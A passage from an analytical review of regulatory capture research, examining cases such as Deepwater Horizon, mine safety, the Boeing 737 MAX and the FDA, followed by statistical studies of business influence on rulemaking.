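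Peltzman gave a less flattering explanation of deregulation in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989). He argued that by the 1970s airlines had spent much of the gain from high fares on extra flights and higher wages, so they had less to lose from deregulation. This explanation is consistent with the economic theory of regulation, but Peltzman acknowledged that it fits trucking poorly, because trucking permits were still valuable when Congress deregulated the industry.

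Whichever explanation is right, the two industries kept their protection for more than forty years, and it took outsiders to end it. Presidents appointed reformers to run the commissions, and Congress then rewrote the law. A world enforcer would have no obvious equivalent of a president or Congress above it. Deregulation was a remedy only because the capture took the form of barriers to entry.

### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

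In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated their safety. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, argues that the agency's appearance of capture is misleading, while accepting that at first glance it was perhaps the clearest case in recent history.

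Much of the charge rested on a 2008 scandal, which Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes in detail. The department's inspector general had investigated 19 people connected with a program that took royalties in oil and gas instead of cash. Nine had accepted gifts from industry, including trips and event tickets, and two of the nine had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. But these employees collected revenue, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports Carrigan's point that the agency managed revenue from Colorado and ran most of its safety work from offices near the Gulf, so misconduct in one unit reveals little about the other.

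A second investigation weakens this defense. For *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General questioned inspectors and supervisors about gifts at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana, whose staff inspected offshore platforms for safety. It found that taking gifts from oil and gas companies had been common there until early 2007, when the agency fired a regional supervisor in New Orleans over gifts from a drilling contractor. One inspector had written in an email that he accepted gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He denied taking gifts in return for neglecting his duties. A cover memo dates all the misconduct to before 2007, but the investigators found that in mid-2008 an inspector checked four platforms run by a company he was negotiating to join.

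There was therefore misconduct on the agency's safety side too. But the investigators finished their report three weeks before the explosion, and it does not concern BP's well. Inspectors had acted on at least some violations, since platform owners who used the company at the center of the inquiry paid $572,500 in fines between 2004 and 2009. The Lake Charles manager told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry", and explained that inspectors and company staff had grown up in the same towns and hunted and fished together. This looks like cultural capture, but many of the friendships began before the jobs, so it is hard to say the industry cultivated them deliberately.

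Carrigan mainly argues that the agency favored drilling because voters and elected officials did. Each law that Congress passed on the subject from 1995 to 2009 mainly encouraged offshore exploration or increased revenue. A 2006 law required the agency to offer 8.3 million acres for lease within a year, and most of that area had been closed to drilling. Carrigan also counted the topics of congressional hearings at which staff of the agency or its successors testified. A hearing could cover more than one topic.

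| Years | Where to drill | Leasing | Environment | Regulation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 28 | 25 | 41 | 22 | 24 |
| 1996–2009 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
| 2010 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| 2011 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2012 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Even the single hearing on regulation between 1996 and 2009 was mostly about drilling on land. Public opinion also moved towards energy production. In 2001, Gallup found that Americans prioritised protecting the environment over producing energy by a margin of 16 percentage points. By March 2010, they prioritised energy production by 7 points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Barack Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". This view was common because US offshore operations had spilled only about 121,000 barrels in the previous 35 years.

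These figures make it hard to argue that the industry pulled the agency away from a Congress and public that wanted less drilling. They are weaker evidence about safety, because wanting more oil does not imply wanting lax inspections, and Gallup did not ask about inspections. The near-absence of hearings on regulation may mean that Congress was satisfied, or that nobody outside the industry was paying attention. Politicians' enthusiasm for drilling was also not wholly independent of the industry. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force met privately with oil and gas executives before it recommended removing obstacles to energy projects.

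The industry's efforts to influence safety rules are more clearly documented. Oil Change International's *API Is Compromised Says Deepwater Report* quotes the national commission that investigated the spill, which found that in 1991 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main oil lobby, asked the agency to postpone action so that the institute could develop its own safety standard. Two decades later, the institute still opposed a mandatory program. Its *Straight Talk about Safety Rules* (2010), dated a week after the explosion, defends its recommendation that the agency suspend its rulemaking and keep the voluntary program. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fossil Fuel Industry Exploits Regulatory Agency* quotes the commission's conclusion that oversight had fallen behind the industry's expansion "often because of industry's resistance". This is evidence of the intent and action that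 Carpenter and Moss require. It is less clear how much the resistance mattered, as the commission also blamed members of Congress and several administrations for failing to support stricter oversight.

Some failures had more to do with competence. Four days before the explosion, BP asked to set a cement plug about 3,300 feet below the seabed, although the agency's rules normally allowed no more than 1,000 feet. An official spoke to BP, accepted its technical reason and approved the request in under 90 minutes. A captured official might have done this, but so might one who lacked the training to question BP's engineers, which is the problem McCarty's model describes.

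The department broke up the agency a month after the explosion because it thought one body should not both earn money from drilling and police it. The commission later agreed that the agency had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling, as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports. Carrigan found that the reorganization did little to change how the staff worked together, since the units had already been separate. But he also found that federal agencies with both regulatory and other duties perform worse on average, so the concern about mixed missions has some basis. By March 2011, less than a year after the explosion, the public again preferred energy production to environmental protection, this time by 9 points. The evidence therefore best supports the narrow charge that the industry helped to delay mandatory safety rules. There is much less evidence that it had turned the whole agency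 against the public's wishes.

### Coal mines

On January 2, 2006, an explosion at the Sago Mine in West Virginia led to the deaths of 12 miners. Four weeks later, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Education and the Workforce, in *Review of Federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's Performance* (2006), accused the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) of consistently abdicating its responsibilities since 2001. Their report opens by complaining that people from the industry had filled the agency's top positions. Critics saw a familiar pattern in which the agency neglected prevention until miners died, enforced the rules more strictly for a while, and then relaxed again.

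The accident itself is uncertain evidence of lax enforcement. After investigating the disaster, the government cited 15 violations and sought $148,400 in penalties for them, but according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, it did not allege that any of them had contributed to the explosion.

The political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer explain the pattern differently in *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture* (2014). They treat the agency as a chain of officials who each respond to the person above them, up to the president's appointees and ultimately the voters. Inspectors go easy on mines when their political superiors want them to, and become stricter when those superiors are replaced or change their priorities after an accident. An agency that took its orders from coal companies should behave much the same under either party.

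Gordon and Hafer tested this on the agency's enforcement after mining accidents. As Moss and Carpenter summarize it, political appointees had a measurable effect beyond the industry's influence, even after Gordon and Hafer accounted for strategic behavior. Changes of leadership and public attention to mine safety together shaped enforcement. Gordon and Hafer describe the lenient periods as "electorally sanctioned pro-business government".

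Events after Sago fit this account reasonably well. Within months, a Republican Congress and president enacted a stricter mine safety law. The agency assessed about 130,000 violations against coal operators in 2007 and 174,000 in 2009, and the share that operators contested rose from 15 to 27 percent. Companies would have had little reason to contest so many citations from an agency they controlled.

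Stricter leadership did not prevent the next disaster. In April 2010, 29 miners died in an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, also in West Virginia, when a former safety official of the miners' union was running the agency. Claims Journal's *Mines Face Safety Citation Blitz* (2010) reports that over the following five months, inspectors issued 2,660 citations at 111 mines and temporarily closed mines more than 200 times. The surge suggests that they had been able to find serious problems all along. Part of the explanation is that operators could delay the harshest penalties by contesting citations, since the agency counted only final violations when it decided which mines were repeat offenders. This was also industry influence, but companies exercised it openly, through appeals and against the agency's wishes.

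Whether conditional forbearance is an alternative to capture depends on where the agency's political superiors got their views. If coal companies help to elect a president who then appoints coal executives to run the agency, enforcement will change with elections, as Gordon and Hafer predict, but the industry will still have got what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters have repeatedly approved is less likely to meet their definition of capture than deregulation that an agency starts on its own. This is a reasonable presumption, but mine safety rarely decides a presidential election. Wallach grants that the distinction between forbearance and capture may be too fine for many observers, but thinks it matters for the remedy. If capture is the problem, more public-spirited regulators should prevent accidents, whereas on Gordon and Hafer's account someone has to win a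 political argument about how to balance safety against other goals.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The charge of capture is better supported in a case that came after Carpenter and Moss's volume. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated the nose was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017 and had left much of the checking to Boeing.

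American law has long allowed this kind of delegation, because the FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which a unit of its own employees checks designs against federal standards on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the crashes the unit had about 1,500 members, whose pay and careers depended on Boeing, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them.

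The official inquiries disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities reported that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. But in January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the certification system effective and recommended keeping delegation.

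The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the most damaging evidence in September 2020. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing also had a financial motive, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots turned out to need simulator training. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, for example over how well the design protected the rudder cables from engine debris.

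These documents meet more of Carpenter and Moss's test than the evidence in any of the older safety cases. The public interest is fairly easy to specify because the law requires the FAA to put safety first, and Boeing's own papers show what it wanted and how it tried to get it. But some of what Boeing did was deception rather than capture, since a company has little need to mislead officials who already do what it wants. In January 2021, in a $2.5 billion settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, though a jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year. The dispute over the rudder cables is better evidence of capture, because the managers who sided with Boeing had heard their own specialists' objections.

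Congress had also encouraged delegation for years, and it expanded delegation again in a law signed about three weeks before the first crash. Boeing had lobbied for that law, as Natalie Kitroeff and David Gelles of the *New York Times* reported in *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019). If the FAA was captured, part of the capture happened in Congress. It was still weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because hardly anyone thinks passengers would be safer if nobody certified aircraft.

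In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the people who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them risk penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems. The FAA may not delegate the review of certain new safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The results so far are mixed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The next month, a review group set up by the law reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit for delegated work to make retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate.

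After the 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress and the FAA still concluded that they could not do without Boeing's engineers. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years in 2025, so in 2026 Boeing employees still do certification work on the FAA's behalf. But in 2019 the FAA took over the final check of each finished 737 MAX. In September 2025 it began sharing that task with Boeing, with FAA and Boeing inspectors issuing the airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks.

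### The limits of the record

Archives are a good source for what people asked for and who supported them. Moss and Decker used them to show that broadcasters disagreed in 1927, and the commission on the Gulf spill used them to trace the oil lobby's resistance back to 1991. Private papers can also reveal a motive or a relationship, as Boeing's contract with Southwest and the Lake Charles inspectors' emails did.

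Finding no trace of improper pressure in the 1927 case is weaker evidence of innocence than finding none at Boeing would have been, because the 1927 evidence rests much more on what interested parties were willing to say in public. The House committee could demand Boeing's internal documents, and the inspector general could search government computers and question staff. The first annual report of the Federal Radio Commission (1927) has sections on its public hearings and on testimony as a guide to its decisions, but a broadcaster who wanted a private favor would not have asked for it at a public hearing.

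Some influence leaves no written record. Officials may, for example, drop a rule before drafting it because they expect the industry to defeat it. Moss and Decker rightly object to filling such gaps by Stigler's method of inferring intentions from effects, because a history that relies on a theory in this way cannot then count as evidence for it. But the gaps remain, and they are likely to be largest where regulators and firms understood each other well enough to put nothing in writing.

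## Case studies of agencies that resisted industry

The studies above checked critics' accusations that agencies had been captured. A smaller group of studies examines agencies that imposed unwelcome rules on powerful industries. The most detailed are Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison of public health agencies. They show that a regulator can overcome industry opposition, and how. But both scholars chose agencies with well-known successes, and the FDA has since lost much of the independence that Carpenter described.

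### The FDA's reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of American drug regulation, Carpenter argues that drug companies feared the FDA for much of the twentieth century. They did so even though the agency looks easy to capture, since it decides whether a company may sell a drug at all and oversees an industry whose world market Carpenter put at nearly $1 trillion in *Corrosive Capture?* (2014), a chapter of the volume he edited with Moss.

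Carpenter attributes this to the reputation for competence and vigilance that the FDA had built with several audiences. In Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA employee describes a public that admired the agency, a Congress that respected it, scientists who broadly accepted its judgment and drug companies that feared it. Politicians who pressured an agency that voters trusted risked being blamed for the next dangerous drug. A company that fought its reviewers would soon need the same people to judge another application. Officials were cautious, as in Carpenter's 2004 model, because they had that reputation to protect.

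Thalidomide is the central example. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed a new drug to go on sale 60 days after the application unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency, found the safety data inadequate and asked for more, which restarted the 60 days. She kept doing this for over a year while the company complained to her superiors. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

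At first few Americans knew what Kelsey had done. Senator Estes Kefauver was holding hearings on drug regulation, and a reform bill that the FDA had helped to draft was stalling in Congress. In July 1962 Kefauver's subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to Morton Mintz of the *Washington Post*, who confirmed the details with the FDA. His article, which Carpenter calls "a carefully timed leak", presented Kelsey as a heroine. President John F. Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and by October Congress had passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. These required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA authority over clinical trials. The tragedy created the opportunity for reform, but the agency and its allies already had a bill and knew how to use the press.

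The FDA then used the law to define how companies develop drugs. It set out the phases of clinical trials, made randomized trials the normal standard of proof, and decided what "safety" and "efficacy" meant in practice. Carpenter calls this *conceptual power*. It is almost the reverse of cultural capture, because the companies learned to see drug development as their regulator did.

Kelsey's success was also unusually easy to demonstrate, because thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies in countries that allowed it and very few in the United States. A world enforcer would find it harder to show what it had prevented, because a ban that held everywhere would leave no country for comparison. People might then conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

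An agency can also stand up to companies without serving the public. People notice the victims of a drug that the FDA should have refused, but seldom notice patients who died waiting for a good one, so an agency that wants to protect its reputation has a reason to approve drugs slowly. In the 1970s critics complained of a "drug lag" behind Europe, and in the 1980s cancer and AIDS patients demanded faster access to new medicines. Carpenter thinks the agency adapted to the patients' demands while keeping its principles and power, whereas many other histories describe it as giving in.

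### Three health agencies and the firearms bureau

Cuéllar, a legal scholar who later became a justice of the California Supreme Court, looked for the same kind of strength in three federal agencies: the FDA, the Department of Agriculture's inspection service and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He discusses them in *Modeling Partial Agency Autonomy in Public-Health Policymaking* (2014) and in *Coalitions, Autonomy, and Regulatory Bargains in Public Health Law* (2014), a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's volume. Cuéllar says an agency has *partial autonomy* when its officials play the main part in a significant change of policy and neither interest groups nor politicians' control of the agency can explain the result.

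| Agency | Measure | Opponents | What the opponents achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 1996 rule restricting tobacco marketing and sales to minors | Tobacco companies | The Supreme Court overturned the rule in 2000 |
| Department of Agriculture | 1996 rule requiring safety plans and bacterial tests in meat and poultry plants | Meat processors | An appeals court weakened enforcement of the salmonella standard in 2001 |
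| CDC | Research and warnings from 1980 linking aspirin to Reye's syndrome | Aspirin makers | Mandatory warning labels came only in 1986 |

Since the early twentieth century, federal meat inspectors had mainly checked carcasses by eye, which could not detect bacteria. In 1993 contaminated hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain killed four children and made hundreds of people ill. Many processors then accepted the idea of writing their own safety plans, but turned against the Department of Agriculture's rule when it added tests for *E. coli* and salmonella. Their allies on the House Agriculture Committee tried to force a compromise. Michael Taylor, the official in charge, had once been a lawyer for the agricultural company Monsanto, but he insisted on the tests and won the backing of the incoming agriculture secretary and the White House.

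Within about two years, salmonella contamination in young chickens had fallen by as much as half. Cuéllar accepts that the rule's exact effect is hard to estimate, but later studies also found less contamination after it took effect. The processors' change of mind matters for diagnosing capture, because a historian who looked only at their early support could have concluded that they had wanted the rule all along.

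The CDC clashed with aspirin manufacturers over Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that attacks the brain and liver of children recovering from infections such as flu. CDC researchers suspected that aspirin raised the risk. The manufacturers asked for more time, but the agency published its findings anyway. It had no power to order a warning label. The health secretary proposed one in 1982, then backed down after the manufacturers objected. The government required labels only after another study had confirmed the link. Reported cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than two a year from 1994. The industry had delayed the label by about four years, and some children presumably died as a result.

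Cuéllar attributes these results to three conditions. The agencies had their own scientists, so they did not have to rely on the industry's claims. They had varied allies, including consumer groups, career staff, political appointees and the White House. They also had public legitimacy, since most people regard health as a technical matter for experts to handle.

A simple model in the article explains why allies matter. An agency head can do nothing, act alone or build a coalition first. Suppose a new rule is worth 10 points to the agency head, and retaliation by the industry would take away 15. If retaliation is 80 percent likely against an agency acting alone, the expected loss is 12, which is more than the rule is worth. If building a coalition takes away 3 points but cuts the likelihood of retaliation to 30 percent, the agency head comes out ahead by 10 − 3 − 4.5 = 2.5. These numbers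 are invented, but they illustrate how the same official facing the same industry might give in or fight. A disease outbreak can also lead an agency head to act, by making retaliation look bad.

For contrast, Cuéllar points to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), whose statutes are narrower. Congress has also attached conditions to the ATF's budget that stop it from gathering some of the information it would need to argue for a new policy. It may not, for example, combine gun dealers' sales records into a central register. A 1986 law also generally limits it to one routine inspection of a dealer each year. These limits on collecting evidence make it hard for the ATF to earn a reputation for expertise.

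But the CDC's ample expertise did not protect it when it studied guns. In 1996 Congress barred it from using injury-prevention funds to promote gun control and took away $2.6 million, the amount it had spent on firearms research the year before. Dedicated funding did not return until the 2020 budget. Cuéllar recognizes that the CDC's standing could erode if people saw its work as part of a cultural dispute. If so, the ATF's weakness may owe more to the politics of guns than to the agency itself, in which case the three conditions explain less than they seem to.

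### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Tobacco is Cuéllar's most ambitious example and the most disputed. The FDA had declined to regulate cigarettes for decades. Under David Kessler, who became commissioner in 1990, its staff built a long record of evidence that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes a device for delivering it. In 1996 the agency issued a rule restricting sales to minors, advertising and sports sponsorship. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the FDA lacked the authority to regulate tobacco. The agency then gave lawmakers technical help with a new bill, and in 2009 Congress gave it broad power over tobacco. Cuéllar credits the agency's persistence for this outcome.

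Wallach objects that there were honest reasons to oppose the 1996 rule, and that every former FDA chief counsel opposed it. The drug law requires products to be safe, which cigarettes can never be, so applying it consistently might have meant taking them off the market and creating a chaotic black market. Wallach also thinks Cuéllar overlooked a classic case of entry-barrier capture. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, fought the 1996 rule but lobbied for FDA regulation in the 2000s, and Wallach suspects it wanted protection from new competitors. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), a law review article, compares the company with the nineteenth-century railroads, which resisted federal regulation until it looked inevitable and then worked to shape it.

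The 2009 law does favor established brands. Cigarettes on the market by February 2007 could stay there, while new ones need the FDA's permission. Limits on advertising also make it harder for a small brand to win customers from a famous one. The law forbids the FDA to ban all cigarettes or to require that they contain no nicotine. Marlboro's competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", and most of them opposed it throughout. Cuéllar takes this as evidence that the industry did not get what it wanted, but one would expect the same opposition if the law helped the market leader at the others' expense.

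But leading health groups supported the law, which banned most flavored cigarettes and revived much of the rule that Philip Morris had fought. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to reduce underage tobacco use by 11 percent by 2019. Cuéllar argues that the company negotiated only because lawsuits and the FDA's campaign had made regulation a real threat. That is plausible, and it fits Wallach's account, since a company that expects regulation has good reason to seek a version that hurts its rivals more than itself. Philip Morris's intent and action are clear enough to meet that part of Carpenter and Moss's test. But to show that the law moved away from the public interest, one would have to show that Congress could have passed a stricter one. The law is best read as a bargain that benefited both the public and Philip Morris, which would be weak capture at most.

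The FDA's later record partly supports both sides. *The Regulatory Capture of FDA's Tobacco Policy* (Weiss, 2024) argues that the agency's tobacco center has fallen short of expectations for reducing harm. The FDA proposed banning menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025. The FDA has also rejected applications for millions of e-cigarette products, many from small firms. By the end of July 2025, every e-cigarette it had authorized belonged to one of four companies: Altria (the parent of Philip Morris USA), Reynolds, Japan Tobacco or Juul. That looks like protection for incumbents, although large firms could also better afford the studies the FDA required.

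### Review fees and deadlines

In Pharmaceutical Executive's interview *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*, Carpenter said that the drug industry had feared the FDA from the 1930s to the early 1990s, but that things had since changed. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The money paid for more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, next by the end of September 2027. *FDA Depends on Industry Funding*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes how FDA officials negotiate the agency's goals with the industry before each renewal. Carpenter told the group that the system was "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda".

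In the 2014 chapter, Carpenter still rejects the old charge that the FDA protects drug companies from competition, but he takes corrosive capture more seriously. By Wallach's account, Carpenter argues that dependence on fees let the industry shape the debate over drug regulation, which led to hurried reviews and a more deregulatory culture. Fees also steer the agency's attention toward drug review. According to ASBMB's *Why is the FDA funded in part by the companies it regulates?*, drug review is well funded, while work that brings in no such fees, such as policing dietary supplements, is not.

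The best evidence of harm concerns the deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After 1992, approvals of priority drugs bunched in the sixth month of review, just before their deadline, and dropped off afterwards. The deadline for standard drugs was twelve months until Congress shortened it to ten in 1997, and the bunching moved with it. Nothing similar had happened at those points in the review before 1992, so the deadlines almost certainly caused the change.

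Carpenter and colleagues then compared the safety records of 337 drugs from the deadline era. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but reviewers may have taken longer over drugs that were riskier in ways the data didn't show. FDA officials disputed an earlier version of the work. In that version, according to the trade magazine MM+M, 14 percent of 97 drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, against 3 percent of 216 others.

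Even if the deadlines did cause harm, that would not prove capture. Patients as well as companies had asked for faster reviews, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefit of getting drugs sooner might outweigh the harm. Regulators also rush when they have not agreed deadlines with companies. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and that the drugs approved then have more adverse effects. December accounted for 18.64 percent of approvals in the places they studied, more than twice its share of the year. Deadlines might therefore do similar damage if taxpayers funded the reviews, but the fees also give companies a regular occasion to bargain over how their regulator works.

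Defenders of the fees can point to gains. The former employee writing in Asterisk judges the recent FDA far better than the celebrated agency of the 1970s, because the FDA's staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019 and it became the world's fastest reviewer. But the share of Americans who thought it did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006. During those years, the FDA was slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks.

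### Aduhelm

In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they looked likely to fail. It later reanalyzed the data and reported that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, though not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. Three advisers resigned after the agency approved the drug anyway, saying that it removed amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients.

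Two House committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA's approval process for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug was "rife with irregularities". FDA staff had held at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges with Biogen in a year, and had written a briefing document for the agency's advisers with the company. This resembles cultural capture. But the Alzheimer's Association and many patients' families had also pressed for approval, and no existing treatment slowed the disease. Officials who wanted to give those patients something might have made the same decision without Biogen's influence.

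After the FDA approved Aduhelm, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, refused in 2022 to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and few patients received it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm, citing a change in priorities rather than doubts about safety or effectiveness. If the FDA's approval was an error, it did limited damage because another public body made its own judgment. If a world enforcer's decisions bound everyone, no other body could limit its errors in this way.

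### The FDA's independence in 2026

Industry fees now make up nearly half of the FDA's budget, but they have not protected it from politicians. *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom health law center, notes that the agency even stops collecting fees during a government shutdown. Seven former commissioners and others have called for the FDA to become an independent agency. Instead, it lost an estimated 15 percent of its staff in 2025, and more than 1,000 jobs were still open in November 2026 (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026).

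Its leadership has been equally unstable. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and the White House withdrew its nominee for the post in November. Gardner reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (2026) that Brenner is replacing another acting commissioner, and that some analysts don't expect a permanent one before President Donald Trump's term ends. Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026), an opinion piece, accuses the administration of tying certain drug approvals to political considerations.

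E-cigarettes show how an industry might benefit from this. Goodwin writes in *Making Americans Smokers Again?* (2026) that in May the FDA gave in to White House pressure and approved fruit-flavored e-cigarettes over Makary's objections. One week earlier, the tobacco company Reynolds American had given $5 million to a political group supporting Trump. The timing does not prove a bargain, and an elected president may have wanted a looser policy anyway. But if the donation did matter, the company could go to the FDA's superiors instead of winning over the agency itself. Carpenter argues that politicians leave a well-regarded agency alone because interfering would lose them support. That protection weakens when many voters distrust the agency, as they came to during the COVID-19 pandemic.

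### What the successful cases can prove

Carpenter and Cuéllar both chose their cases knowing how they had turned out. Those cases refute the claim that industries always control their regulators, since one clear exception is enough, but they cannot show how often agencies win or which conditions make them win. Suppose 100 agencies had scientists, allies and public legitimacy. Someone who studied only the agencies that beat an industry would find all three conditions every time, whether five had won or 95.

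Cuéllar says that the cases do not show that the model fits all public health policymaking. Moss and Carpenter go further, writing that many regulators have "surprisingly strong immune systems" and recommending that research on prevention start with past successes. Studying successes is a sensible way to find out what might work, but estimating how well regulators generally resist industry also requires counting the times similar agencies lost.

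While Kessler's staff were preparing the tobacco rule, the FDA was also trying to tighten control over dietary supplements. It had the same commissioner, laboratories and reputation in both fights, but this time the industry had popular allies. Supplement makers and health food stores persuaded a huge number of customers to write to Congress, which in 1994 passed a law that lets companies sell most supplements without first proving to the FDA that they are safe or effective.

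Whether a case counts as a success can also depend on when it is judged. The FDA's tobacco campaign looked like a failure in 2000 and a triumph in 2009, and after the menthol and e-cigarette decisions it looks more like a partial success. Estimating how often regulators prevail would require choosing a sample of disputes without regard to who won and following them long enough to see whether the results lasted.

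## Statistical studies of rulemaking and lobbying

Statistical studies come closer than case studies to showing how often industry gets its way, because they cover many rules or lobbying disputes regardless of who won. They suggest that American agencies often change draft rules in the direction business asks for, and that rich firms do better than poor ones. But in broader lobbying disputes, most of which involve Congress, the richer side wins only about half the time. None of these studies measures the public interest, so they are evidence of influence, which is necessary for capture but not enough to prove it.

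### How researchers compare the texts

American law makes these studies possible. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a draft, accept comments from anyone, and consider them before it adopts a final version. Lawyers call this *notice and comment*. The agency discusses the comments in a preamble published with the final rule. Researchers can therefore see what the agency first proposed, what each commenter wanted and what the agency decided.

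In the earlier studies, researchers read these documents themselves and recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule was stricter or looser than the draft. They then tested which commenters' wishes the changes matched. Later studies use software to find wording that appears in both a comment and the final rule but not in the draft. Software can cover hundreds of thousands of comments, but shared wording is a less direct sign of a commenter's success than a reader's judgment.

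Both methods measure changes from the draft rule, which can be misleading. In 2010 Congress told the Federal Reserve to limit the fees that large banks collect from shops on debit card payments. These fees then averaged about 44 cents a payment. The Federal Reserve's draft rule capped them at 12 cents, but after heavy lobbying, the final rule allowed 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase. The banks gained at least 9 cents a payment compared with the draft, but lost about half of what they had been charging. An agency that expects pressure may also draft a stricter rule than it wants, to leave room for concessions.

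### Business comments and final rules

The political scientist Marissa Golden carried out one of the first studies of this kind, *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998). Golden read the comments on 11 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency, the federal highway safety agency and the housing department. Businesses sent most of the comments on the environmental and highway safety rules, and ordinary citizens sent hardly any. But Golden found that businesses did not generally dominate the results. The agencies seldom changed a draft much, and they were more likely to change it when commenters agreed with one another.

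A larger study, *A Bias toward Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), analyzed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found a clear tilt toward business. Only comments from business helped predict how the final rule would differ from the draft. Business had more influence on rules where it sent a larger share of the comments.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If agencies respond to agreement among commenters, as Golden found, and most commenters are businesses that want the same thing, business will usually get its way even if officials have no bias toward it. The rules Yackee and Yackee studied drew an average of only about 50 comments, so many were probably routine matters that few outsiders noticed. Golden studied only 11 rules, too few to exclude a moderate tilt toward business.

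Susan Webb Yackee, who co-wrote the 2006 study, examined capture directly in *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013), a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's volume. The chapter defines capture as control of an agency's decisions by an outside group, and treats influence as necessary but not sufficient for control. Yackee applied this definition to Department of Transportation rules from 2002 to 2005. As Wallach describes the test, an industry controls an agency if it takes a sustained and disproportionate part in rulemaking and consistently influences the results, at least where its influence seems to go against what other political actors want. Yackee found evidence of capture.

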